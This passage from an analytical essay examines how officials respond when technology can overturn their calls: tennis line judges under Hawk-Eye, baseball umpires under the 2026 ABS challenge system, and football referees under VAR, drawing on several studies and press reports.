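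With review, the mistakes left standing fell from 13.9 to 9.0 per 100 balls. If officials had kept making calls as before, mistakes would have fallen only to 10.2. So if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a forecast that ignores how officials respond to review understates its benefit by about 1.2 mistakes per 100 balls.

The forecast errs in the other direction if a mistaken "in" call is much the worse of the two. Suppose a mistaken "out" call costs 1 and a mistaken "in" call costs *R*. Per 100 balls, the forecast and the observed results give these benefits:

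Forecast: 1.89*R* + 1.79

Observed: 1.50*R* + 3.36

The harm added by extra "in" mistakes equals the harm prevented by avoiding "out" mistakes when *R* is about 4. Above that ratio, the added harm is greater, and a forecast that ignores the officials' response overstates the value of review.

A ratio of four would be hard to defend in tennis, where either mistake can lose a player the point. It is easier to imagine in medicine, where one kind of mistake can do far more harm than the other. More broadly, officials respond to how a reversal affects them, which may have little to do with how much the mistake harms anyone else. In Kellogg Insight, David Almog gives the example of a bail judge who might start to release fewer people if an algorithm could overturn the judge's releases. The judge would then be reversed less often, but some defendants who should have gone home would stay in jail.

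The framework also includes the harm that reversals themselves cause. Review reversed 1.4 mistaken "out" calls per 100 close balls. At the same correction rate, it would have reversed 1.8 if officials had not changed how they made calls. By calling "in" more often, officials prevented some of the tournament's most awkward moments, but they also missed more balls that had landed out.

The break-even ratio of four is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on the fall in initial mistakes from 13.9 to 12.5 per 100, some or all of which may be chance. If mistaken "in" calls had risen by the same amount but the total number of mistakes had not changed, the break-even ratio would be about 1.2. A forecast that ignored the officials' response would then overstate the value of review even if a mistaken "in" call were only slightly worse than a mistaken "out" call. A tournament or hospital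 would need a much more precise estimate of the change in accuracy before it could rely on this kind of calculation.

### How far to trust the comparison

Review was not assigned to tournaments at random. Six of the seven tournaments without it took place in 2005, and the 28 with it ran from 2006 to 2008. Some events, including Dubai and Washington, appear only in the later period. Anything else that changed over those years, such as how the tour trained its officials or assigned them to events, could also have affected the calls. Almog and colleagues repeated the comparison using only events that appear in both periods, which removes differences between events. But this leaves fewer matches, and the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive.

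The timing is also ambiguous. Officials took more than a year to shift fully towards calling balls "in". After challenges began, the share of the closest balls that they called "in" rose by about 0.45 percentage points a month, though a trend of that size could be chance (*p* = 0.11). A slow rise would fit officials learning how reversals played out, but it would also fit a gradual change in officiating that had nothing to do with challenges.

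Because the data don't identify officials, the study can't track individuals from the first period to the second. The line judges of 2005 may have changed their habits, or tournaments may have brought in different people. The missing identities also make it hard to interpret another of the 2024 results, that the shift appeared clearly in the early rounds but not from the quarter-finals on. Tournaments tend to give late rounds to their best officials, who may be less inclined to favour the safer call, but late rounds also have different stakes and provide fewer matches to analyse.

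Hawk-Eye was off by an average of 3.6 mm, so some calls counted as mistakes may have been correct when the ball landed two or three millimetres from the line. This makes the error rates for the closest balls less reliable, but it would explain the shift only if the cameras had changed in a way that favoured one side of the line.

### From a psychological cost to a "human response"

Almog and colleagues were more confident in the 2024 version, reporting that officials' overall performance had improved and attributing the changes to the psychological burden of being overruled by a machine. Kellogg Insight presented the result to the public as an 8% drop in the mistake rate, which is the same 1.1-point difference divided by a starting rate of 13.6%. In that article, Daniel Martin, another of the researchers, distinguished the officials' own accuracy from that of the final decisions, which he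 described as "way better". That claim is better supported, since review removes mistakes even if officials judge no better than before.

The researchers also tried to measure how much being overruled bothers officials. They modelled an official who values a correct call at 1 and an uncorrected mistake at 0, and who finds paying attention tiring. They then estimated how the official must value reversed calls to produce the calls observed within 20 mm of the line. A reversed "in" call had a value of 0.91, almost as good as a correct call. A reversed "out" call had a value of −1.0, twice as far below a correct call as an uncorrected mistake is. They concluded that officials cared twice as much about wrongly calling "out" once a machine could expose them.

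That estimate is unreliable because it uses the wrong probabilities. The model requires the chance that a ball was in, given that officials called it "in". Before review, 1,216 of the 1,363 "in" calls within 100 mm were right, or 89%. The 2024 version instead used 85%, the share of balls landing in that officials called "in" (1,216 of 1,433). The inputs for balls within 20 mm contain the same error. Even with the right inputs, the model could not separate embarrassment from a wish to avoid arguments about replays, because either would lead an official to avoid having an "out" call reversed.

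The abstract of the November 2026 version refers to "human responses" and does not describe what officials feel. It still reports a shift in the mix of mistakes, and it adds how officials react to overturns within matches. It no longer reports an improvement in accuracy, only that there was no evidence of a decline within 100 mm of the line.

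## Whose standard does an official apply when the machine has the last word?

Tennis courts have painted lines, so Hawk-Eye could change officials' calls without changing what they were judging. Baseball's strike zone is invisible and varies with the batter, and for most of the sport's history umpires decided in practice where its edges were. In 2026 Major League Baseball gave the final decision to a system with its own version of the zone, and umpires' calls moved towards that version.

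### How a pitch gets reviewed

The league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), sets out the rules. The batter, pitcher or catcher has about two seconds to challenge a call, without help from teammates or coaches. The stadium's video board and the television broadcast then show an animation of the pitch hitting or missing the zone. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when ABS confirms the umpire's call. A team with none left at the start of an extra inning gets one. In 2025 spring training trials, challenges averaged 13.8 seconds.

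The ABS zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of home plate. It is 17 inches wide, like the plate, and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. For a six-foot batter, that is 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle.

Umpires had been calling a rounder zone that extended, at its extremes, from 24.2% to 55.6% of the batter's height. For the same batter, it reached two inches lower and an inch and a half higher than the ABS zone. The two zones had almost the same area (449 square inches against 443, when the batter had two balls and two strikes), so they differed mainly in shape. An umpire could call a strike on a low pitch over the middle of the plate that ABS would call a ball, and a ball on a pitch in the top corner that ABS would call a strike.

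ABS overturned 54% of challenged calls over the regular season, according to *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026). This figure doesn't measure how often umpires were wrong overall, because players challenge only a few calls and pick the ones they doubt. In the 2025 trials, they challenged 2.6% of called pitches. On the rest, the umpire's own idea of the strike zone decided the call.

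### How the league chose the zone

Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, traced how the league arrived at this rectangle. They interviewed seven league executives and 11 fans, watched trial games and attended umpire training camps. The 2025 rulebook defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional space over the plate, from just below the batter's kneecap to midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, when the batter is ready to swing. The league spent seven years turning that definition into software and ended up with a different definition.

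The machine's first strike zone, in 2019, was three-dimensional. But a curveball drops so steeply that it can clip a corner of that zone and still look far too low to hit. Such a pitch is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires usually called it a ball, and players complained when the machine called it a strike. The league switched to a flat zone at the front of the plate and later moved it to the middle. While making these changes, it asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes. One executive recalled umpires warning that if they called those pitches strikes, "the dugouts are going to go crazy".

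The top and bottom of the zone took as much trial and error. The league set the top at 56% of the batter's height in 2021 and at 51% in 2022, then tried following each batter's stance in 2023. The tracking was not reliable enough for that, so in 2024 the league went back to standing height, with the top at 53.5%. It also watched how different settings affected strikeouts and walks, because it believed fans wanted more balls hit into play. Shrinking the zone reduced strikeouts but increased walks. The final setting gave slightly fewer strikeouts.

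So when ABS corrected umpires in 2026, it held them to a standard shaped partly by umpires, and partly by the limits of the cameras and the league's interest in an entertaining game. Wang and colleagues conclude that a technology used to enforce a rule "constitutes what the rule is". That is clearly true of a challenged pitch, but it is true of other pitches only to the extent that umpires adopt the machine's zone.

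### Measuring where umpires draw the line

Lee and colleagues set out to measure how far they had. They collected 4,114,256 pitches that 141 umpires had called balls or strikes between 2015 and 24 August 2026. Where ABS had overturned a call, they restored the umpire's original one. The older tracking data gave each pitch's position at the front of the plate, so they calculated where it crossed the middle from its speed and acceleration. This let them compare all twelve seasons with the same 2026 rectangle, without assuming that earlier umpires had been trying to apply it.

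The main analysis uses the 842,456 pitches that passed within three inches of one edge and well away from the corners. For each season and each edge, the researchers fitted a logistic curve:

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*d* + *α*)/*σ*))

Here *d* is how many inches inside the machine's edge the pitch passed, and is negative for pitches outside it. *α* is how far beyond the machine's edge the umpires' own boundary lies, where they call half the pitches strikes. *σ* describes how gradually their calls change from ball to strike around that boundary. The full model also adjusts for the count of balls and strikes, the umpire and several other influences.

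Some invented values show how the two parameters affect mistakes, judged by the machine's zone:

| Umpire | Mistaken strikes, one inch outside | Mistaken balls, one inch inside |
|---|---|---|
| *α* = 0.5, *σ* = 1 | 38% | 18% |
| Boundary moved to the machine's edge (*α* = 0) | 27% | 27% |
| Same boundary as at first, but sharper (*σ* = 0.8) | 35% | 13% |

Moving the boundary is a change of threshold, while sharpening it is a gain in sensitivity.

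Both parameters had been changing for years before ABS arrived, so a simple comparison of 2026 with 2025 would attribute changes already under way to the system. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to the eleven annual estimates from 2015 to 2025, extended it by one year, and calculated the range in which a new season should fall 95% of the time.

In 2026, the umpires' boundary lay further in than the range forecast from the earlier trend, both for the zone as a whole and for every edge except the top. The gap was largest at the bottom and outside edges, where umpires had been most generous to pitchers. Their sharpness, or how well they could tell which side of their boundary a pitch was on, stayed within the forecast range at every edge.

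A forecast from eleven data points is crude, and the three edges were measured in a single season, so they are not independent confirmations. Still, all the departures from the forecast are towards the machine's zone.

### What happened to each type of pitch

The raw rates of disagreement with the machine's zone show the same pattern. These are Lee and colleagues' figures for pitches near an edge, comparing the average for 2015–25 with 2026:

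| Pitch | Outside pitches called strikes | Inside pitches called balls | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% → 25.0% | 15.3% → 15.4% | 27.1% → 19.9% |
| Sinker | 43.7% → 25.6% | 14.7% → 14.5% | 27.5% → 19.5% |
| Cutter | 44.1% → 26.8% | 15.5% → 14.8% | 28.2% → 20.6% |
| Slider | 45.1% → 27.8% | 14.9% → 15.1% | 27.7% → 21.0% |
| Curveball | 43.5% → 29.2% | 14.3% → 15.5% | 26.1% → 21.9% |
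| Changeup | 40.8% → 20.2% | 13.3% → 18.1% | 26.9% → 19.2% |

Almost all the improvement comes from mistaken strike calls. For every type of pitch, these fell by more than the earlier trend predicted. Mistaken ball calls hardly changed, except on changeups, which are slow pitches disguised as fastballs.

For every 100 changeups just outside the zone and 100 just inside it, umpires in 2015–25 called an average of 41 of the former strikes and 13 of the latter balls, for 54 mistakes. In 2026 the figures were 20 and 18, for 38 mistakes. Over those 200 pitches, a pitcher who relies on changeups lost about 21 strikes on pitches outside the machine's zone and about five on pitches inside it.

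Signal detection theory puts the threshold for changeups at −0.44 before 2026 and −0.04 after, where a negative number means a lean towards "strike", so the lean nearly disappeared. Sensitivity also rose, from 1.34 to 1.75, but this compares 2026 with an average over eleven years in which umpires were steadily improving. The sharpness of their boundary on changeups in 2026 did not depart significantly from that trend. That improvement probably also explains why mistaken balls stayed flat on most other pitches, when an inward shift alone should have increased them.

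"Mistake" is an odd word for the older calls, though, because the ABS rectangle did not yet exist. An umpire in 2018 who called a strike on a pitch an inch below where the rectangle is now may have been following the rulebook, or the custom that players expected. *Umpire Scorecards*, a website that grades umpires, has switched to the ABS zone because it is now "the operative definition of a strike", according to the site's *Automated Balls and Strikes*. The site also stopped allowing some tolerance on close pitches, which makes about 1.5 more calls in every 100 count as wrong. Grading pre-2026 umpires by the new zone lowers their accuracy by roughly another half a percentage point. An umpire who called every pitch exactly as before would therefore look about two percentage points less accurate.

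### Do overturns teach umpires the zone?

Lee and colleagues tested whether umpires learned the new zone by being overruled. They compared calls after an overturn with calls after a rejected challenge at the same edge in the same game. When ABS changed a ball to a strike, umpires became more generous at that edge for the rest of the game (*p* = 0.014). When it changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to become stricter, but this could be chance (*p* = 0.145). Their calls at the other three edges did not clearly change, so umpires appear to have corrected the specific edge they had got wrong.

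Neither effect was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, before any new overturn. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect, and many small effects could add up over a season. But there is no direct evidence that umpires learned the strike zone gradually from individual overturns.

Successful challenges also corrected umpires more often for calling too small a zone than for calling too large a one. Catchers and pitchers challenge balls, while batters challenge strikes. *The ABC's of ABS* (Eggers, 2026) reports that catchers made 4,641 challenges up to 31 August and won 58.5% of them. Batters made 4,041 and won 48.6%, and pitchers made only 159 and won 40.9%. ABS therefore turned roughly 2,780 balls into strikes and 1,960 strikes into balls. Near the edges of the zone, however, umpires were still more likely to call a pitch outside the zone a strike than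 a pitch inside it a ball.

Players' choices account for the mismatch. When the umpire's call was wrong by one to three inches and the side it hurt still had a challenge, the batting side challenged about 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side about 31% to 65%. Lee and colleagues can't say why, though the catcher may have the better view, or the two sides may value a reversal differently. They found that challenges followed the information players had at the time more closely than the exact position of the pitch. A pitch that fools both the player and the umpire is therefore unlikely to be sent to the machine for review.

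An umpire who wanted only to avoid being overruled would lean slightly towards "strike", since batters let more mistakes go. Fear of reversal could still explain why the zone shrank, because the counts above come from umpires who had already tightened it. If they had kept calling outside pitches strikes as often as in 2015–25, batters would have had far more mistakes to contest, and overturned strikes could well have outnumbered overturned balls. An umpire worried about reversals had good reason to move most of the way to the edge of the machine's zone and stop a little short. The 2026 figures fit this behaviour, but they would also fit umpires who were sincerely trying to apply the new zone and hadn't finished adjusting.

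### Stars, ordinary players and the count

Before 2026, umpires called different strike zones for different players. Lee and colleagues grouped players by how often they had been selected for the All-Star Game, the annual exhibition between the league's best players. Batters with more selections generally faced a smaller zone, which helped them, and pitchers with more selections tended to get a larger one. These gaps narrowed in 2026. The evidence is clearer for batters than for pitchers.

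Umpires' favouritism toward famous players is the best argument for taking the standard out of their hands. No written rule called for it, and a newcomer had no way to appeal against it. ABS sets every batter's strike zone using the same percentages of height, so an umpire who favours a star risks a public reversal.

Umpires also kept their long-standing habit of calling a larger zone when the batter has three balls and no strikes, and a smaller one when he has two strikes and no balls, which softens the advantage of whichever side is ahead. The ABS rectangle stays the same at every count. In 2026 umpires shifted their zone inwards at every count, which brought them closer to the machine at three balls and no strikes but could carry them further inside its edge at two strikes and no balls, where their zone was already tight. They seem to have moved their whole zone without changing how they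 varied it, perhaps because they do not notice that they vary it.

### A new zone and a new reviewer

The league introduced challenges and the new definition of the zone in the same season, for every umpire at once. Lee and colleagues therefore warn that the shift could reflect the threat of review, the new definition, or both. They adjusted statistically for differences between the official zones, but no group of umpires worked with the new zone but without challenges. The tennis study had weaknesses too, but the position of the lines did not change.

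Umpires may have changed their calls because the league had redefined a strike, much as a judge follows a statute as amended by the legislature. They may also have given up their own reading of the rule because they disliked being reversed. Both probably happened, and the data can't show how much each contributed.

Umpires lost some effective authority. An umpire used to decide both where each pitch went and where the strike zone ended. The rulebook was supposed to define the zone, but it also made the umpire's judgement final, and for years umpires as a group called a zone that differed from the written one. They still make the first call on every pitch and judge by eye where the ball went, but they have less and less say over where the zone ends.

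Much of the umpires' say over the strike zone has passed to the league. When the league wanted a different zone, it used to have to persuade umpires to call it. It had already weakened their position in 2001, when it began using a camera tracking system to train and evaluate them. With ABS, if executives decide next winter that the bottom of the zone should be 26% of a batter's height, the machine can apply that from the first game, and players will challenge umpires who don't. When umpires resisted calling the steep curveball a strike, the league listened because it still needed their cooperation to make the system credible, but it may need that cooperation less now.

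### What umpires say about it

Very little of the testimony comes from umpires who worked the season. No active major league umpire had commented publicly a week into the season, according to 99% Invisible's *RoboUmp Hits the Big Leagues* (2026), and the podcast's producer guessed that they did not want to risk their jobs. Retired umpires spoke more freely. As the season opened, Blum (2026) quoted Richie Garcia, a major league umpire from 1975 to 1999, who called the system "embarrassing to the umpires that are calling the game". Dale Scott, another former umpire, told Eggers that challenges had been very successful overall but that it would be hard "to be critiqued in real time", especially two or three times with the same batter at the plate.

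C.B. Bucknor's game in Cincinnati on 28 March became the standard example. Players challenged eight of his calls and ABS overturned six, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. All six changed from strikes to balls. Two came on consecutive pitches to Eugenio Suárez, and the crowd cheered each correction. The podcast's producer had hoped that robot umpires would spare the human ones some abuse, but thought they had brought Bucknor more. When a machine makes every call, people can blame the machine, but a successful challenge shows thousands of people that a particular umpire was wrong.

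Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026), relaying another journalist's reporting, says some active umpires were "quietly stewing" over a "near-impossible standard". They have a point about the closest pitches. EssentiallySports reports that Gary Darling, a former umpire, complained that ABS overturns calls on pitches that miss by a tenth of an inch. That is less than the system's median error, which league officials put at 0.17 inches in figures cited by Wang and colleagues. The officials were 99% confident that any error would be under 0.48 inches. Cricket lets the umpire's call stand when its ball-tracking is this uncertain, but baseball has no such margin. The ABS animation shows the ball in one place, and fans whom Wang and colleagues interviewed cited it as a reason for thinking the system almost perfectly accurate.

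According to EssentiallySports, Scott also believes that umpires now make calls to avoid being overturned. This is a secondhand report of a retired umpire's opinion, but it agrees with Stark's account of the minor leagues and with the shift that Lee and colleagues measured.

Umpires even seemed to favour having ABS judge every pitch, according to Dodger Blue (2025), a news site that covers the Los Angeles team. Wang and colleagues found no clear figure for umpires' views as a group, though many league executives said that some umpires would rather have full automation than face scrutiny on every call. By contrast, in a 2024 league survey of players and coaches, 54% wanted challenges, 38% wanted human umpires alone and only 8% wanted the machine to make every call. The challenge system preserves the umpire's formal authority largely because other people value it. That authority can leave the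 umpire responsible for every call while someone else decides what a correct call is.

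## Does video review make referees more confident, and do others trust them more?

When a baseball player challenges a call, the machine's ruling is final. In football, the video assistant referee (VAR), a fellow referee with a better view on video, can only recommend a change, and the referee who made the original call makes the final decision. Football's rules protect its officials' authority better than baseball's do, but when English referees go to look at a replay, they change their decision about 95% of the time.

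### How a video review works

The International Football Association Board (IFAB) sets football's laws. Its *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* requires referees to decide first as if there were no VAR. They may not give "no decision" and wait for the video, because IFAB expects this to cause indecisive refereeing, too many reviews and serious problems if the technology fails. But letting play continue counts as a decision, so a referee who is unsure about a tackle can wave play on and still comply.

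The VAR then checks the footage of every possible goal, penalty and red card, usually without interrupting the match. If he finds a "clear and obvious error", or a serious incident that the officials missed, he tells the referee, who decides whether to hold a review. This standard favours the original call, as does cricket's margin for uncertain ball-tracking. A VAR who thinks a penalty was probably a mistake, but not clearly one, should let it stand.

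The referee usually relies on the VAR for questions of fact, such as whether a player was offside. For matters of judgement, such as the force of a tackle, he usually watches the replays himself on a monitor beside the pitch. He makes the final decision in both cases. Roberto Rosetti, who led the VAR project for FIFA, world football's governing body, told reporters at the 2018 World Cup that "the VAR doesn't decide" (Sports Business Daily, 2018). The protocol also lets a referee use the monitor for a question of fact if this will help "sell" the decision, so some visits serve more to persuade the players than to inform the referee.

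The list of calls open to review grew in 2026. VARs could already review goals, penalties, direct red cards and cards shown to the wrong player on the offending team. IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026) added red cards that follow a clearly wrong second yellow, and cards shown to a player when someone on the other team committed the offence. Competitions may also let the VAR correct an obviously incorrect decision to award a corner kick, if this doesn't delay play.

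In *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (2020), Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues studied 2,195 matches in 13 countries. VARs made 9,732 checks, between four and five per match, with a median length of 22 seconds. These led to 795 reviews, about one every three matches. Referees went to the monitor in 534 of them, which took a median of 62 seconds, and relied on the VAR's information in the other 261, which took 15 seconds. The share of correct decisions rose from 92.1% to 98.3%, so the share of wrong decisions fell by nearly four-fifths.

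Those matches took place between 2016 and 2018, when VAR was new. Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026), in *Psychology at the screen*, point out that Spitz's team also left out "grey zone" incidents, on which its panel of referees disagreed. Leaving them out probably makes VAR look more effective than it is, since a second opinion on those incidents may be no better than the first.

### How often do referees keep their call?

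Walker and colleagues reviewed match reports from four Premier League seasons, 2021–22 to 2024–25. Referees went to the monitor 250 times in 1,520 matches. In five cases the referee had not seen the incident, so he had no decision to defend. In the other 245, referees changed their decision 233 times and kept it 12 times. Sky Sports' *Do Premier League referees ever overrule the VAR?* counted 54 changes after 55 recommendations in part of the 2023–24 season. The Everton manager, Sean Dyche, asked "What is the point?" after a referee's visit to the monitor got one of his players sent off in a cup match.

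Referees could change 95% of the calls they review at the monitor without deferring to the VAR at all. VARs are supposed to send referees to the monitor only when they think the call was clearly wrong. If VARs are right 95% of the time, a referee who judges every replay independently and correctly will change 95% of those calls, while one who obeys blindly will change all of them. The two behave differently only when the VAR is wrong, so those few cases show how much effective authority the referee still has.

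*The effects of VAR interventions on self-rated mental fatigue and self-rated performance* (Samuel, Englert and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that Premier League VARs were wrong in six of 48 interventions in the first part of 2022–23. If an eighth of the recommendations in Walker's data were also wrong, referees should have kept about 31 of their calls. They kept 12, which would mean they often accepted bad advice. But VARs may have done better in other seasons. Halfway through 2025–26, BBC Sport's *VAR Errors Increase* (2026) listed two wrong interventions, against 47 overturned calls. If the advice is that accurate, even a fully independent referee would hardly ever keep his call.

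*Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event* (Samuel, Galily and colleagues, 2020) allows a more direct test, using official records of the first 212 Israeli Premier League matches with VAR. Referees went to the monitor 80 times, changed 55 calls and kept 25. Nine of the calls they kept were wrong, and three times they changed a correct call because of a VAR's error. The records list 20 mistaken interventions, so referees resisted most of the bad advice. If they had always followed the VAR, they would have made about 20 wrong decisions at the monitor instead of 12.

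Israel's VARs were new to the job and wrong about a fifth of the time, so referees had good reason to rely on their own judgment. Changing a call at the monitor also earned referees a low mark for the match, which gave them another reason to stand by the original call. They had the formal authority to do so, but the referees' union suspended some of them for one to three matches after they rejected the VAR's view. One referee described the conflict he felt at the monitor as "loss vs. profit".

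The way a referee sees the replay may also make him more likely to agree with the VAR. He knows the VAR thinks he has made a clear mistake, and the VAR chooses the angle and speed, although the referee can ask for others. Under the protocol, officials should generally use slow motion only for facts, such as the point of contact, and judge the intensity of a foul at normal speed. UEFA, which governs European football, recommends starting with the clearest angle of the alleged offence, then showing a close-up at half speed, then a wider view at normal speed. A referee who follows this order studies the contact several times before he sees it again at normal speed.

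Video footage alone doesn't settle a decision, either. Icbay (2026), in *The Interactional Accomplishment of Refereeing Decisions in VAR Protocols*, analyses how the two officials reach a decision and emphasises how much work they do in conversation to turn what they see into a ruling.

Counting calls as "kept" or "changed" can hide some of a referee's independence. In a 2024–25 match between Chelsea and Bournemouth, the VAR sent Rob Jones to the monitor over a possible red card for David Brooks. Jones found no conclusive evidence of violent conduct but thought Brooks had been reckless, so he showed a yellow card. The Premier League (2025) used the case to explain that a referee keeps all his options at the monitor, including a yellow card, which the VAR cannot recommend. Walker and colleagues class the one yellow-card decision in their data as an overturn.

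They also noticed that nine of the 12 calls that referees kept concerned the home team. They suggest that home supporters near the monitor may influence referees, and that leagues could move the monitor into the tunnel. But 60% of all reviews concerned the home team, so chance alone would produce about seven of the 12.

### Does the video referee's seniority matter?

A referee may care who gives the advice. Research on other workplaces suggests that senior professionals often disregard instructions from lower-status colleagues whose job is to oversee them. *Who Rules in Times of the Video Assistant Referee?*, by Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues, looked for a similar pattern in 531 matches from the top Dutch league between 2019 and 2021. Referees averaged nine years' experience at that level and VARs just under six, though both came from the same pool and swapped roles during the season.

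Younger and less experienced VARs recommended more reviews, and more of their reviews ended with the original call standing. But the difference in rank between the VAR and the referee had no detectable effect, so junior VARs seem to have raised more doubtful cases, which any referee might have rejected.

The estimates fit this reading. Each extra year of a VAR's experience was associated with 0.027 fewer reviews per match and 0.022 fewer confirmed calls. The second analysis, like the first, has one observation per match, so it seems to count confirmed calls per match rather than the share of reviews that confirmed the call. If so, about four in five of the extra reviews by inexperienced VARs left the original call unchanged. The results for official rank are harder to interpret because ranks run from 1 (highest) to 5 (lowest), so the negative coefficient would mean that low-ranked VARs recommended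 fewer reviews, the opposite of what the paper's text reports.

Status may matter more at an earlier stage, when the VAR decides whether to speak up. One Israeli referee blamed VARs' errors partly on their wish to please the referee on the pitch, and another said that a VAR does not want to "screw the referee". The reversal rate does not include cases in which a VAR stays silent to spare a colleague. In the BBC's count for the first half of 2025–26, 11 of the 13 VAR errors were failures to intervene, though VARs may also have stayed silent because they were strict about what counts as a clear error.

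### What referees say about confidence and stress

Before VAR, a referee who suspected he had made a terrible mistake could do nothing about it. Howard Webb, a former Premier League referee, once had only a gut feeling that a penalty he had awarded was wrong. He was left hoping that Cristiano Ronaldo would miss, but Ronaldo scored.

Israeli referees reported some relief from this kind of pressure. Eleven of the league's 17 referees answered a questionnaire for Samuel and colleagues' 2020 study, rating the effects of VAR from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). They gave an average of 2.45 for reduced pressure and 1.55 for increased pressure. The effect on self-confidence averaged 1.91, but the referees rated only its size, not whether their confidence had risen or fallen. Three referees thought the change had turned out well for them, four thought it had turned out badly and four were neutral. The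 lead researcher was also their union's sport psychologist, and much of the other evidence came from his regular sessions with them. They may have been unusually open with him, or wary because their union employed him.

Turkish referees described a similar mixture. Samuel and colleagues (2024) summarise interviews with 20 of them, who said that VAR gave them confidence because they could put a wrong decision right, but that having to correct a call was stressful. They were mostly describing confidence that the match would end without a disastrous mistake. A referee could gain that confidence while becoming less sure that their own next call will be correct.

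The 2024 study also tried to measure the negative effects of a VAR intervention on the referee. Nine Israeli referees rated their mental freshness before, during and after 44 matches, nine of which included an intervention. After those nine matches, they averaged 2.11 on a five-point scale, where lower numbers mean more fatigue, compared with 2.51 after the others. They also rated their own performance lower, at 5.2 out of 7 compared with 5.7. Yet when the researchers asked them directly, the referees said the intervention had hardly affected the rest of their match.

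The referees may have been protecting their pride, as the researchers suggest, but they may also have been right. A difficult match can both tire a referee and lead to the mistake that makes the VAR intervene. Referees knew that an intervention could lower their official mark, which may have affected how they rated themselves. Nine such matches are too few to separate these explanations.

*Football referees issue more yellow cards following VAR interventions* (2024) reports a pattern that could mean referees try to reassert control after a correction. But players may also be angrier after a disputed review, in which case the extra cards would be weak evidence about the referee's confidence.

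### Do referees leave calls to the video room?

Some Israeli referees thought their colleagues had stopped making difficult decisions. One complained that they "run on the field just waiting for the VAR" to decide. Others reportedly gave cards and penalties according to what they expected the VAR to see, much as some baseball umpires learned to call the machine's strike zone. In England, according to GB News' *VAR and referees errors increase in Premier League*, the former striker Alan Shearer said in 2026 that referees had become "too reliant" on VAR and that their standards were suffering.

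If Shearer is right, referees' initial decisions should have become less accurate. Referees in Israel made 81 critical errors in the first two thirds of the 2019–20 season, compared with 69, 49 and 52 in the three previous seasons. But video may have exposed mistakes that assessors used to miss, and the referees were learning a new system in half the time IFAB recommends.

English figures show no such jump. An independent panel judged 86% of Premier League referees' initial decisions correct over the first 25 rounds of 2024–25, up from 85% a season earlier. In the first half of 2025–26, overturned calls fell from 57 to 47, while missed interventions rose from seven to 11. Adding these together and subtracting the VARs' wrong interventions gives about 56 initial calls that needed correcting, compared with 61 the year before. GB News later reported that referees' own errors had risen over the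 season, so the trend isn't clear. All these figures date from after VAR arrived in 2019, so they can't show whether English referees judged better without it.

League policy has moved some calls to the video room. As of the 2025–26 season, assistant referees in the Premier League no longer stand on the goal line at penalties to check whether the goalkeeper moves too early, because that is now solely the VAR's job. Policy also helps explain why English referees hardly used their monitors in VAR's first season. ESPN's *VAR in the Premier League a learning curve for everyone* reported that the league had told referees to use the monitors sparingly and that the clubs were happy with this.

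### Do spectators trust the referee more?

Outsiders often say that VAR undermines referees. *Under Review* (Laumer and Schwehn, 2025) uses public statements to examine how the views of fans, coaches, players and journalists might threaten referees' sense of their professional role. The study shows what referees hear from others, but it can't show whether they feel diminished. The Israeli referees rated VAR's effect on how the public saw them higher (2.55) than its effect on their own confidence (1.91).

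In *How Soccer's Video Assistant Referee (VAR) Influences Belief in Human Referees' Competence* (Behavioral Scientist, 2018), Lalin Anik, a business professor at the University of Virginia, describes experiments suggesting that video review hurts referees' standing. She also quotes Arsène Wenger, the former Arsenal manager, who predicted that video would give referees "more credit, more authority, and fewer mistakes."

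Anik showed an American online panel three incidents from the 2018 World Cup. More than 70% thought that one was a penalty and that another wasn't, so she treated these as clear cases. Opinion on the third, a tackle on France's Antoine Griezmann, split about evenly. She then asked other participants to rate the referee after imagining either that he had made a single decision or that he had used VAR to confirm or overturn his first one.

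In the clear cases, participants thought most highly of a referee who got the call right without help. If his first call was wrong, they rated him poorly even when he corrected it, though less poorly than if he let the mistake stand. In the ambiguous case, overturning the call hurt his reputation whichever way he finally ruled, and using VAR may have helped him only if he confirmed his original decision. A referee who cares about his reputation therefore has a reason to stick to a doubtful call, even after seeing footage that makes him less sure of it.

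Anik and Newman (2018) give a somewhat harsher account, in which participants rated referees lower for using VAR even when the review confirmed the original call. Anik suggests that stopping to look at a screen makes a referee seem unsure. Neither account gives sample sizes or effect sizes, and the research had not yet been peer reviewed. Participants also rated an imagined referee after watching short clips, and had no team to support or bad call to resent. A supporter whose team has just been spared a wrongly awarded penalty may be more grateful for the review.

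Participants also believed that VAR led referees to take more risks and make more mistakes. Referees awarded 29 penalties at the 2018 World Cup, up from 13 in 2014, which Anik and Newman take as support for the idea that referees make bolder calls when video can correct them. But VARs also spot fouls that referees miss, such as the handball that gave France a penalty in the final. More penalties could therefore mean fewer mistakes, as Spitz and colleagues' figures suggest.

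Wenger was right about mistakes, at least where officials can agree on the correct answer, but his hope for more credit looks weaker. Anik thought people might become less critical as they got used to VAR, but in the summer of 2024 Norwegian supporters disrupted a series of matches in protest, once by throwing hundreds of pastries onto the pitch, according to Front Office Sports' *Fans Are Waging War on VAR. Can the Tech Survive the Backlash?* More camera angles also cannot settle how far back a referee should look when deciding whether an earlier foul belongs to the same passage of play, which people argued about at the 2026 World Cup, according to Western University (2026).

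Protesters are not a random sample of supporters, and many critics of VAR object more to the delays, or to not knowing what officials are reviewing, than to the referee. Laumer (2026), in *No Var Is Also No Solution*, found that when a round of the German cup was played without VAR in 2025, its absence set off a wider argument among coaches, journalists and former referees about the quality and fairness of referees' decisions. People may find it harder to forgive a referee's mistake when they know a replay could have corrected it.

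## Do officials lose skill when a machine does the judging?

Minor-league baseball allows a more direct test of officials' skill than football does, because some umpires used a machine that called every pitch and many of them later went back to calling pitches themselves.

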